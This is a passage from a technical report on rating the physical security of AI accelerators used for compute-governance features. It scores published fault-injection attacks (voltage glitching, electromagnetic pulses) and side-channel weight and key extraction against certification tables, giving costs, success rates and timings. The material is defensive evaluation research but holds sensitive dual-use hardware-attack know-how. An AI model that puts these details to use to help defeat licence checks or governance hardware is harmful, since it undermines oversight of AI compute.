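An exploit against Qualcomm's trusted execution environment, a protected area of the main processor for sensitive software, illustrates the complaint about attacks with several parts. It combined four vulnerabilities. The attacker started with control of an Android media process, took over a trusted application, and then gained control of the protected area's operating system. O'Donoghue gives each vulnerability 6 to 8 points for identification.

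Adding those scores would give 24 to 32 points. The PSA Certified catalogue rejects that method because it would count the same expert and equipment four times, and tells evaluators to combine the attacks factor by factor. If one expert with standard equipment spent up to a month on each vulnerability, the chain would score 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 11 in total. A finished program that anyone could run within an hour would add 2 points for exploitation, bringing the final score to 13, which is below Basic.

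That low score is reasonable, since a working program could spread to many devices. But it barely distinguishes a product that can be broken through one flaw from one that can be broken only by combining four. According to O'Donoghue, successful remote attacks on these environments are rare, and almost every known one needed several vulnerabilities.

Some of the criticism applies less to AI accelerators. Governance features have to resist an owner who holds the chip, so emphasizing physical attack is appropriate. Updates also help less when the owner is the attacker, because a rollback counter prevents a return to old firmware only after someone has installed the new version, and the owner can decline to install it. The objections about software still apply in full, because an accelerator runs tens of megabytes of firmware, and one flaw could let an attacker unlock every chip of that model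 without laboratory equipment.

The usual reply is that few other methods are established and accepted, and O'Donoghue agrees that this is why evaluators apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for. GlobalPlatform is preparing a catalogue of hardware and software attacks, along with a new way to score software attacks. Its draft levels depend on how well the attacker knows the product, how long the analysis takes and how advanced the tools are. The group also lists AI agents as a new question in estimating the time needed to find a flaw. That work is unfinished, and other schemes have so far mostly borrowed from the smartcard table or required less testing.

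### Schemes that borrow the ratings

PSA Certified, a scheme for chips in connected devices, takes its points directly from the JIL table. Its laboratories examine the root of trust within a fixed time limit. A product must resist every attack that scores up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4. A product can therefore pass even the highest level while vulnerable to attacks that would make a smartcard fail AVA_VAN.5.

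GlobalPlatform drops the row for open samples because it assumes attackers can obtain chips before they are locked. It also assumes that the attacker already controls the ordinary software outside the protected area, so it awards no points for gaining that control. Accelerator evaluators could adopt this second rule unchanged, since the owner controls the server and its operating system from the start.

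The catalogue scores several glitch attacks, brief disturbances of the power supply or clock, that make a chip accept unsigned software as it starts:

| Attack | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One glitch exposes a key shared by all devices | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| One glitch, repeated on each device | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Two glitches, repeated on each device | 11 | 12 | 23 |

The last total should probably be 21, because the catalogue describes the repeat attack as taking up to a week but scores it as up to a month. Either way, requiring a second glitch adds very few points. Giving each device its own key adds 7 points, more than the hardest package adds in ENISA's laser example.

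These figures also suggest how much an unprotected connection could lower an accelerator's rating. Suppose its secure block resists every attack below 31 points, but the circuit that receives the licence decision can be defeated by a single repeated glitch. The licence feature as a whole would rate 20 at most. PSA Certified's catalogue covers this kind of weakness in a chapter on the interface to a trusted subsystem, with entries for probing the connection, tampering with messages on it and replacing the subsystem altogether.

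DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) takes a different approach to reuse, allowing a vendor to have a component evaluated once and use the evidence in every device that contains an identical one. It comes from a group that included Google, Samsung, two laboratories and the American and British certification schemes. The profile includes requirements on physical attack, fault injection and replayed data, and specifies an interface for composite evaluations. But it requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level of vulnerability analysis.

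The rules for international recognition may help explain the low level. According to Mujal, the worldwide agreement on Common Criteria certificates covers collaborative profiles like this one, and other certificates only up to about EAL2. The European SOG-IS agreement covers higher levels for certain types of product, but the United States does not belong to it. The Commerce Department could choose to trust a European AVA_VAN.5 certificate for an accelerator's secure block, but neither agreement would require it to.

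OpenPRoT is an open-source firmware project for roots of trust. Its *Threat Model* bases its attacker profile on version 3.2.1 of the JIL ratings but does not adopt their pass mark. The profile covers remote and physical access, skill levels from layman to expert, and equipment up to bespoke. The assets to protect include private keys, boot measurements and anti-rollback counters, so the list fits accelerator governance better than a typical smartcard's list does.

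Companies that build OpenPRoT into a product must write their own table of threats, defences and test results for the hardware. The threat model sets no minimum score, so two companies could complete the same table with very different levels of protection. If a laboratory scored the product, it would give no points for secrecy to the open firmware, and the hardware would have to make up the difference by making the attack slower or requiring more expensive equipment.

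## Fault injection on server, phone and embedded AI processors

An attacker who can make a chip run unauthorised firmware may not need to break its certified key store. Most processors start from a boot ROM, a small permanent program that checks the manufacturer's signature on the next code before running it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that new firmware could make existing accelerators require regular authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. But it warns that a voltage glitch can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. The owner could then install a version without the authorisation check.

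At full load, a Blackwell accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at roughly one volt, so around 1,000 amperes flow into the package, and rows of capacitors steady the supply. A glitch that upsets a smartcard might have no effect on a supply like that. However, researchers have used mostly inexpensive equipment to take control of three complex, fast processors, none of them a data-centre accelerator, by attacking each one just after it switched on.

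### Three attacks on the first code a chip runs

AMD's server processors contain a secure processor, a separate Arm core with its own memory. It signs attestations and guards the keys that stop a cloud company from reading its customers' virtual machines. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues disturbed the secure processor's supply voltage on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips. The boot ROM then accepted the researchers' public key in place of AMD's, and the secure processor ran their code. Apart from the server, they needed a $30 microcontroller and a $12 programmer.

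Even after tuning, only 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts worked. But each attempt took about three seconds, and the equipment could repeat them unattended. If an attempt takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average wait is

*T* = *t* / *p*

For the Zen 3 chip, 3.14 seconds divided by 0.00129 is about 41 minutes, close to the 46.5 minutes the team reports. The average on Zen 1 was 13.5 minutes. Successes were unevenly spread over time, so an attacker could wait much longer than average.

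The team extracted the secrets from which each chip derives its attestation keys. As proof, they published signatures of their paper's title, which anyone can check with AMD's public keys. On Zen 3, AMD had tied the attestation key to the firmware's version number so that an update would replace a leaked key. But the researchers could give their own code the highest possible version number, which let them derive valid keys for every version. An attacker could buy a processor, extract its keys this way, and then use them from anywhere.

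Nvidia's Tegra X2, introduced in 2016, combines a GPU with general-purpose cores and was used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) glitched its boot processor with a hobbyist logic board and a few cheap components. The glitch opened a hidden bootloader that Nvidia uses for testing and disables in finished products. Their first two successes came after about eight hours of automated searching. After they narrowed the search, the attack worked in under ten seconds, and usually in under two. The attack gave them the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt later firmware.

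They also had help from boot code for related Tegra chips that someone had leaked on GitHub. Nvidia's development kit, which anyone could buy, served as an open sample because it let them run their own test program on the boot processor.

MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a phone processor, is the newest of the three chips. TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre process from the same family as Blackwell's. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how Ledger's security team disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses from a small coil. The team used tools whose designs Ledger had already published, and gained full control of the boot processor at its highest privilege level. They made about one attempt per second, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts worked, so a success took between 2 and 17 minutes on average.

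| | AMD secure processor | Nvidia Tegra X2 | MediaTek Dimensity 7300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 14 nm (Zen 1); 7 nm plus an older die (Zen 2 and 3) | 16 nm | 4 nm |
| Disturbance | Supply voltage | Supply voltage | Electromagnetic pulse |
| Equipment cost | About $42 | Low, no total published | No total published |
| Success per attempt | 0.13–0.20% | Not published | 0.1–1% |
| Search before first success | Under 6 hours | About 8 hours | A few days |
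| Average time to repeat | 13.5–46.5 minutes | Under 10 seconds | A few minutes |
| Result | Own code, attestation keys | Own code, firmware keys | Own code, full control |

The AMD result is weaker evidence about advanced processes than it looks, because the secure processor in Zen 2 and Zen 3 probably sits on a separate input/output die, made on an older process than the 7-nanometre dies that do the computing. The MediaTek result is therefore the best evidence that small transistors do not prevent these attacks. Ledger sells cryptocurrency wallets built around secure elements, so it benefits from showing that phones are insecure, but MediaTek did not dispute Ledger's finding and replied that electromagnetic attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip.

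The same team has since broken into a MediaTek phone in 45 seconds, according to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds* (2026). That attack exploited a flaw in the boot software, so it is not evidence of how well the chip resists physical faults.

### Scoring the three attacks

The scores below list identification points first, then exploitation points. The last row uses the level most favourable to the chip wherever there is reasonable doubt.

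| Factor | AMD secure processor | Nvidia Tegra X2 | MediaTek Dimensity 7300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 3 | 5 + 3 | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples and package preparation | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase subtotals | 11 + 7 | 11 + 7 | 13 + 9 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 22 |
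| Band | Basic | Basic | Enhanced-basic |
| Most generous total | 23 | 23 | 26 |

Ledger's project took more than a month, running from February to early May 2025. The 2021 papers do not give the length of the whole project, so their totals in the table are based on the assumption that it also took more than a month. If the work took between a week and a month, those totals would fall to 16. The generous totals are based on the assumption that developing the attack needed several experts and repeating it needed one. For the two voltage attacks, they are also based on more than four months of development.

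ENISA lists electromagnetic fault workstations as specialised equipment, but Ledger's tools may well be cheap enough to count as standard. If so, the MediaTek attack would also score 18, the same as ENISA's laser attack on a bare die and close to the 20 points listed in GlobalPlatform's catalogue for a glitch that an attacker must repeat on each device.

The leaked Tegra code earns no points because anyone could download it. Exploitation time includes preparing the circuit board, so it counts as "under one day" even though the Tegra glitch takes seconds. A ready-made attachment, like the one the group Team Xecuter built for the Nintendo Switch, could cut exploitation time to under an hour. The total would then be 15, too low for any rating.

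Nvidia supplies the Tegra's encrypted firmware as a common file, so every chip that runs it must be able to recover the same decryption key. An attack that steals this key therefore scores only the 11 points for identification.

The scores show how far ordinary commercial processors can fall below the AVA_VAN.5 level. Even on the generous reading, the MediaTek attack scores five points below the threshold. Nobody had certified these three chips at that level, so the scores don't show that an evaluation laboratory made a mistake.

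The cost of repeating a cheap attack matters more for accelerators than these totals reflect. A fault that lets the owner run unsigned firmware usually lasts only until the next restart, so the owner would leave the equipment attached. Buhren and colleagues note that their microcontroller fits inside a standard server case. If similar equipment worked on accelerators, 300 sets would cost about $12,600, less than half the price of one Blackwell. An average wait of 46 minutes at each restart would matter little to someone training a model for weeks.

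### A small target on a large chip

A large chip's size protects it less than expected because the attacker can target one small block. AMD's secure processor is a single core, and on Epyc motherboards it and the main cores are powered by separate voltage regulators. A voltage glitch therefore doesn't have to overcome the current that feeds the rest of the chip.

Faults are also easier to inject during boot. On the Tegra X2, the boot processor's supply switches on before the supplies for the main processor and GPU, so the circuits that draw the most power are still off during the attack. The boot ROM does almost the same thing at every start, which makes its timing fairly predictable. After a failed attempt, the attacker usually only has to restart the chip. Because manufacturers cannot rewrite a boot ROM after production, the weakness may remain for the life of the chip.

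Outsiders would have to find out whether an accelerator's root of trust has a similarly exposed supply. If it does, the 1,000 watts the chip draws during training would offer little protection at startup. A licence check during a training run would be harder to disturb, because the chip is at full power and its timing varies more. But the owner controls the workload and could leave the accelerator nearly idle while attacking the check.

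An accelerator's owner might not need to attach equipment to inject faults. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) describes an attack in which a server's management controller lowered an Intel processor's supply voltage through the voltage regulator. The owner of an accelerator would normally control the server's management controller too.

### What does get harder

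Moving voltage regulation into the processor's package would make the power supply harder for an attacker to reach. Encrypting the commands between the chip and an external regulator would help much less, because an attacker could replace the regulator, as Buhren and colleagues note. Even full integration would not stop attacks that use electromagnetic pulses, which act on the circuit without using its supply pins.

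A chip with many power domains also takes longer to understand. Bittner and colleagues had no public map of the Tegra's power supplies, so they had to work out which of three main ones fed the boot processor. They also had to modify the circuit board because its capacitors smooth out short disturbances. A modern accelerator has more supplies and more capacitors, including some capacitors inside the package.

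In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker has to find the right place on the die. At one position per square millimetre, a 100-square-millimetre phone chip would have 100 positions to test, and Blackwell's two dies together would have about 1,600. The attacker would also have to remove the heat sink and keep the chip cool without it, which is easier at startup than under full load.

Clock jitter, meaning small variations in timing from one start to the next, makes an attacker miss more often. Designers can increase it by adding random delays. If the signature check could happen at any of 100 equally likely moments and a glitch could hit only one of them, Buhren's 46.5-minute average would rise to about 78 hours.

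Most of these obstacles affect identification far more than exploitation. Once one attacker has found the right power supply and the right place on the die, later attackers can get both from the script. Random delays are an exception because every later attacker faces them again. Even so, a repeat attack that takes three days instead of a few hours scores only one more exploitation point in the rating table.

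### Newer processors and data-centre GPUs

The vendors responded differently to these attacks. Nvidia reproduced the Tegra attack and told Bittner and colleagues that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. MediaTek informed the affected phone makers and advised anyone who needs stronger protection to design it into the product. AMD acknowledged Buhren's findings but gave no official statement. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Zen 3 server chips, so attackers may no longer need voltage equipment for those chips.

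Physical fault injection still works on some newer Nvidia hardware. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports successful electromagnetic fault injection on two embedded modules, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Blackwell-based Jetson AGX Thor. A setup costing under $1,000 also worked on the Orin Nano, while heat, throttling and imprecise timing made the Thor harder to attack. The faults corrupted data on its way to or from memory but did not break the boot process, so they do not show that Nvidia's newer boot protections have failed.

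Nobody appears to have published a voltage or electromagnetic attack on a data-centre GPU. Research on fault attacks against graphics cards has focused on Rowhammer, in which software reads certain memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. *BlockJack* (2026) lists five such attacks on separate graphics cards. One of them, *GPUThor* (2026), produced errors on Nvidia workstation cards that the memory's error correction could not repair. In one case the attackers could gain higher privileges even with error correction switched on. Those cards use GDDR6 memory, while large accelerators use HBM, so the results may not apply to large accelerators.

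The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that data-centre GPUs resist physical faults. Few academic groups can risk damaging a $30,000 chip, and companies that test their own products rarely publish the results.

### Detectors and redundant checks

Smartcards commonly carry sensors that shut the chip down when its voltage leaves the normal range. Large chips can carry them too, and having several power domains can help. Bittner and colleagues describe an Nvidia patent in which circuits in one domain monitor the voltage in another, so that a disturbance to one supply does not also disturb the circuit that detects it. They consider the idea promising but warn that some glitches may cause errors without triggering the alarm.

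Other detectors measure the effect of a disturbance rather than its cause. A drop in voltage slows transistors, so a monitor can check whether a signal still arrives on time. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) presents such monitors, which designers can spread across a chip with automated tools. It cites an encryption engine, built on Intel's 4-nanometre-class process, whose built-in checks cover 99.1% to 99.99% of errors. Advanced chips can therefore strongly protect a small, important block.

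Software can add redundant checks at little cost:

- The boot program can verify a signature twice, so that one skipped instruction is not enough.
- It can store "yes" and "no" as long numbers that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other.
- It can keep a running count of completed steps and stop if the count is wrong.

Bittner and colleagues found most of these measures in the leaked code for a related Tegra chip, but the X2 did not have them. The checks add some running time, which matters little for a program that runs once at startup.

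Redundancy and random delays work best together. If a second check stopped 99% of the glitches that would otherwise succeed, and the signature check could happen at any of 100 moments, Buhren's average wait would grow 10,000-fold, to about 323 days. The extra time would add one identification point and seven exploitation points, raising the attack's score from 18 to 26. The score would still be below 31 because the equipment is cheap and the attacker needs only one chip.

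A detector that permanently disables the chip after repeated alarms could be much more effective. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, every failed attempt sets off the alarm, and the chip disables itself after ten alarms. The attacker would have about a 2% chance with each chip and would destroy around 50 chips for every success. Adding the random delays would raise that to about 5,000 chips. This is far above ENISA's limit of 500 for a mass-produced product, so the attack would count as not practical.

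False alarms limit how sensitive designers can make such a detector. An accelerator's current can swing sharply when a calculation starts or stops, which might trigger a sensitive monitor even without an attack. If one chip in 1,000 wrongly disabled itself each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year, worth at least $3 million. Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false alarms among their design goals. A designer could reduce these losses by making early alarms force a restart and disabling the chip only after many alarms, but this would also give an attacker more attempts.

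A chip does not need to erase or disable anything if a successful fault gains the attacker nothing. Buhren and colleagues propose deriving the attestation key from a fingerprint of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then produce a different key, which a remote verifier would reject. The drawback is that every genuine update also changes the key. The scheme would protect location checks and signed reports, but it would not stop an owner who only wants to run an accelerator without a licence and does not need to prove anything to a server.

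### How a laboratory tests these defences

A laboratory first looks for any disturbance that has a visible effect, then narrows down its timing, strength and location. It must distinguish between normal operation, a crash, an alarm, and an error that triggers no alarm. ENISA also expects evaluators to consider attacks on the sensors. An attacker might disconnect a sensor, change its behaviour, or find a voltage or a moment that it does not cover.

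Open samples are especially useful on complex chips. The developer can provide one that signals when the sensitive operation begins, or one with caches and automatic voltage changes switched off to make its timing steadier. The evaluator can also test the hardware sensors without the software checks to see how much each contributes.

A long run of failures limits how often an attack is likely to work, though it does not prove that a chip is safe. If *N* independent attempts all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 / *N*. Showing that a glitch works less than once in 100,000 attempts therefore takes about 300,000 attempts with no success. At AMD's pace of one attempt every 3.14 seconds, that would take 11 days. If an accelerator needed 30 seconds per attempt, it would take 104 days on one bench. The result would cover only the timings, strengths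 and locations that the laboratory tried.

Counters need a separate test. ENISA warns that a voltage disturbance while a chip increments a stored counter can leave the memory in a marginal state, which may let an attacker roll the counter back. A checksum can reveal the damage. For an accelerator that counts computing work or licence use, the laboratory would have to interrupt the update at many moments and check that the counter never returns to a lower value.

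## Electromagnetic measurements on GPUs and AI inference chips

A fault attack needs only one well-aimed disturbance, but a side-channel attack on a GPU requires picking out a faint signal from thousands of simultaneous operations. Researchers have still made side-channel measurements work on several AI chips, mostly to attack neural networks. Governance features depend instead on keys, which a chip uses in a different place and at different times.

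### Weights from two small Nvidia GPUs

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a company that paid for the training often wants to keep them secret. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers with a built-in GPU. The modules ran a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network.

The attack depends on how a GPU adds up a long series of products. It cannot do this in one step, so it keeps a running total:

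*s*ₙₑw = *s*ₒₗd + *w* × *x*

Here *x* is an input the attacker knows and *w* is a secret weight. An attacker who knows the old total can try each plausible value of *w*, work out how many bits in the chip's register would flip when the new total replaces the old one, and compare the predictions with the recordings. The attacker recovers the secret one piece at a time, as with a key. A 16-bit weight has about 35,000 plausible values, and an 8-bit weight has 256.

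| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Compute blocks in the GPU | 1 | 8 |
| Clock speed | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Network layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Recordings needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Time to record | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1–2 days | 1 day |
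| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The team removed the heat sinks, cooled the modules with a fan, and placed a small probe between capacitors near the chip. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion samples per second, and they saw no leakage at rates below 5 billion. They also needed a second, identical module where they could set the weights themselves to learn when each one leaked.

Horvath and colleagues did not extract a whole network. Extracting five million weights at six minutes each would take one machine about 57 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. On the Orin Nano, totals in the deeper layers depend on four weights at once, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations to test. They consider full extraction beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

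Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. That advice does not help when the attacker owns the chip.

### How noise multiplies the measurements

Averaging reduces random noise, but slowly. If the noise in one recording has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *N* recordings has a standard error of *σ* / √*N*. To bring that error down to *e*, an attacker needs

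*N* = (*σ* / *e*)²

Suppose one bit of a secret shifts the probe's reading by 1 unit, and the attacker wants a standard error of 0.2 units to see the shift clearly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, the attacker needs (10 / 0.2)² = 2,500 recordings. If unrelated activity raises the standard deviation tenfold, to 100 units, the attacker needs a hundred times as many recordings, or (100 / 0.2)² = 250,000.

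At 100 recordings per second, the recording time grows from 25 seconds to 42 minutes. Both are under an hour, so the extra noise would not by itself add exploitation points in the rating table. Another tenfold rise in noise would require 25 million recordings, which would take almost three days and add 4 points.

Noise from independent sources grows with the square root of their number. A hundred equally noisy compute blocks doing unrelated work would produce ten times the noise of one block if the probe picked them all up equally. The number of measurements an attack needs would then rise in proportion to the number of busy blocks.

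Giving a GPU more work does not always add much noise to the measurements. When Horvath and colleagues had the Orin Nano process 16 inputs together instead of one, the number of threads (separate streams of instructions) rose from 512 to 7,232, but the number of recordings needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The chip could run only some of those threads at once, so most of the extra work lengthened the calculation instead of adding noise.

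### Getting some of the signal back

An attacker can start by placing a small probe coil just above the compute block that handles the secret, where it picks up that block's signal much more strongly than those of distant blocks. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) photographed the Orin Nano's die in infrared to decide where to place the probe. They attacked the Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern AI.

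*Kraken* also uses the chip's parallel work as part of the signal. A Tensor Core instruction on this chip multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. Earlier attacks predicted the bit flips from one of those products and treated the rest as noise, while *Kraken* adds the predictions for all 16. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of recordings needed. Combining signals from three moments that involved the same weight reduced the number to just over 10,000 in one example. However, the team chose inputs that isolated one weight at a time, which an attacker on a large language model could not normally do.

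Averaging works when the attacker can repeat the same calculation with the same secret and input. In a second experiment, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna one metre from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with a sheet of glass in between. They made 2 million recordings of a language model and averaged them in groups of 500, which cuts random noise by a factor of about 22. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in each sum. In three tests, the correct eighth weight ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. The team says this long-range attack has limited practical use, but the experiment shows that a large, fast GPU leaks information about individual weights even with its cooler in place.

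In a profiling attack, the attacker does much of the measuring on a chip they control, recording known secrets to learn what each one looks like. They then need far fewer recordings from the target. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, made 2,415 recordings for each of 50 sensitive words while a language model produced them on a Raspberry Pi 5. Their software could then identify which of the 50 words the model was producing from a new recording, with 97.2% accuracy. The model ran on an ordinary processor at a fixed clock speed, and the team used a marker signal to line up the recordings. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training ones, so an attacker who trained on one chip and measured another might do worse.

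For an accelerator, the practice chip could be an open sample from the developer or a second unit of the same model. A second unit is enough for studying weights, because anyone can load a known network onto a GPU. It may not be enough for studying keys, because the owner usually cannot load a known identity key into the root of trust.

### The structure of a network

Recovering the structure of a network takes far fewer measurements than recovering its weights. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs trained neural networks at up to 4 trillion operations per second. The attack aimed to recover the type and settings of every layer, such as the number and size of its filters.

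The researchers removed the fan and heat sink, divided the chip's surface into a 10-by-10 grid, and found the square with the strongest signal. Then they worked through the target network one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran the possible configurations, up to 5,530 of them, on the same device and picked the one whose emission best matched the target's. They needed only one recording per configuration. Their equipment included a commercial probe station with a motorised table, a high-end oscilloscope, and a device that detected a pattern in the signal to start each recording at the right moment.

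Across 18 real networks, the method recovered the settings with an average accuracy of 99.91%. The errors were small. In one network, the team read a 965-node layer as having 963 nodes. Each layer took about three hours, so the 75-layer ResNet-50 would take more than nine days.

Parallel activity helps this kind of attack. A change in the layer's size or type alters the work of the whole array, so the attacker can use the combined emission. One recording can therefore be enough to determine the layer's size or type, while recovering a single weight may take millions.

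Pankner, Gnad and colleagues present another electromagnetic attack on the Edge TPU, prompted by concern about devices that process biometric and medical data. Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered complete network structures from a GPU's emissions, measured from several metres away. *Energon* (2025) uses a GPU's power draw and temperature to study transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

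### Power measurements on a data-centre GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that power an Nvidia H200, which belongs to the class of chip that governance proposals target. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software used a single recording to classify the GPU as training a model, running one, or doing something else. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

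Here the regulator would use the measurement. The chip's own power readings pass through software that the owner controls, but an inspector could own and read the external probe. Someone would still have to install the probe and protect it from tampering.

The result is weak evidence about whether an attacker could read a key from the same cables. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, where one cycle lasts at least 50 microseconds, long enough for a 1 GHz processor to complete 50,000 clock cycles. The probe can therefore show the broad phases of a training step, but probably not the individual values the chip handles. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times per second, while the *BarraCUDA* team needed at least 5 billion samples per second to see leakage. A small probe directly above the H200's die might pick up much finer detail, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test one.

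### Weights and keys leak in different places

A model's weights pass through the main compute array, which takes up much of the die and may be running thousands of threads. The identity key stays in the much smaller root of trust. The owner controls when the array runs and can request an attestation while it is idle. In the earlier example, that would reduce the number of recordings the attacker needs from 250,000 back to 2,500. A GPU that leaks little about its weights under full load might still leak its key when the array is idle.

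An accelerator can leak from its multiplier array and still protect its signing key. The chip signs only occasionally, so splitting the key into random shares might make each signature several times slower without anyone noticing. Applying the same defence to every multiplication in the array would sharply reduce the computing power that customers pay for. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* therefore do not show that an Nvidia root of trust leaks.

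The number of useful recordings also depends on the operation. To compute an ECDSA signature, the chip multiplies the same private key by a different public number each time, so an attacker can combine recordings of thousands of signatures. The nonce changes with every signature, so averaging across signatures does not help reveal it. An attacker has to learn enough about the nonce from a single recording, as Roche did with the YubiKey, or combine small pieces of information about many nonces.

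Firmware decryption could give an attacker far more data. If an accelerator decrypts a 16-megabyte firmware file with AES, a standard cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, it uses the key about a million times at each start. Restarting the chip repeats the decryption, which usually happens before the main array starts working.

A key is also a much smaller target than a model, with 256 bits to recover rather than millions of weights. An attacker can check each candidate key against the chip's public key, so if the measurements leave a few bits uncertain, a computer can try all the combinations.

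### What a laboratory would have to measure

The laboratory would first need a claim to test. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia places advanced physical and side-channel attacks outside the scope of its confidential computing feature, which protects data on GPUs such as the H100. Outside researchers also have limited information about the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines the components of the root of trust but fills some gaps with informed speculation.

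With the developer's help, the laboratory could list every operation that uses a secret key, including signing attestations, decrypting firmware and setting up encrypted links. It would need an open sample with known keys and a signal that marks the start of each operation. It would then scan the package and the power supply for places where emissions depend on the key.

Laboratories usually begin with a statistical test called test vector leakage assessment. The evaluator makes one set of recordings with a fixed secret and another with random secrets, then compares the two sets at every moment:

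*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁ / *n*₁ + *v*₂ / *n*₂)

For each set, *m* is the average reading, *v* is the variance and *n* is the number of recordings. A value of *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 suggests leakage. Chance produces such a value about once in 150,000 comparisons, so a recording with 400,000 time points, like those from the Jetson Nano, would have two or three false alarms on average. For this reason, Horvath and colleagues checked their results with a second method.

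A positive test shows that the emission depends on the secret, but not that an attacker can recover it. The laboratory would have to attempt a full key recovery and count the recordings needed, with the array idle and with it busy. It should then repeat the attack on a finished accelerator without the marker signal, using a profile made on a different chip. Those results would supply the time, skill and equipment levels for the rating.

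Suppose an expert needed more than a month and a specialised bench to develop the attack, and a proficient attacker could repeat it in two hours on a similar bench. With no points for knowledge, samples or the package, the attack would score 13 for development and 9 for repetition, a total of 22. A designer might run dummy work on the array during every signature. If that raised the noise tenfold and recording took up nearly all of the two hours, a repeat would take about eight days and the score would rise to 25. The key would still be 6 points short of AVA_VAN.5, so the root of trust would need its own defences.

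None of the GPU and Edge TPU studies described here measured a signature or any other cryptographic key operation, so they cannot provide such a score. A side-channel test of a root-of-trust design on a separate chip would be more relevant. But leakage also depends on the layout, power wiring and neighbouring circuits, so the laboratory would have to measure the design again inside the accelerator.

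## Stacked memory and large packages: rating an accelerator by the smartcard table

An AI accelerator's root of trust shares a package with other dies and stacks of memory. Nvidia's security documents treat that package as a barrier attackers are unlikely to cross, but the smartcard table gives a package at most 6 points, however hard it is to open. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the connections inside an HBM package, so any score for such an attack is an estimate. The evidence is better for ordinary server memory, which three research projects attacked cheaply in 2025, and for the work that GPU repair shops already do.

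### From the lid to the circuit board

A current accelerator has four main layers between its cold plate and the circuit board. The spacings below are typical values for this kind of package, not Nvidia's own figures.

| Layer, from the top | What it does | Spacing of the contacts beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal lid | Spreads heat and keeps the package flat | None |
| Processor dies and HBM stacks, side by side | Calculate and store data | About 0.05 mm |
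| Silicon interposer or bridges | Connect the dies to each other | About 0.15 mm |
| Organic substrate | Carries power and signals to the board | About 1 mm |

The processor dies lie face down, with their bare backs towards the lid. Nvidia's H100 has one continuous silicon interposer, while Blackwell has small silicon bridges set into an organic layer.

A bank card with contacts sends all its data over one wire. Each HBM stack in Blackwell has 1,024 data wires, which makes 8,192 for the eight stacks. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that Rubin's newer memory doubles the width of each stack's connection. Its 16,384 wires each carry up to 10.8 billion bits per second, so the total is

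16,384 × 10.8 billion / 8 ≈ 22 trillion bytes per second

At that speed, a bit lasts about 93 trillionths of a second, long enough for a signal to travel roughly 14 millimetres. An extra 5 millimetres of wire would delay the signal by about a third of a bit. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to reach this speed and expected the first Rubin chips to run closer to 20 trillion bytes per second. If memory makers have so little margin on an intact package, an attacker who adds a tap to the wires would probably have to slow the memory down.

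Rubin can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell. Rubin's lid has two parts, and Nvidia added a separate stiffener because large packages tend to bend as they heat up.

### The package as a security boundary

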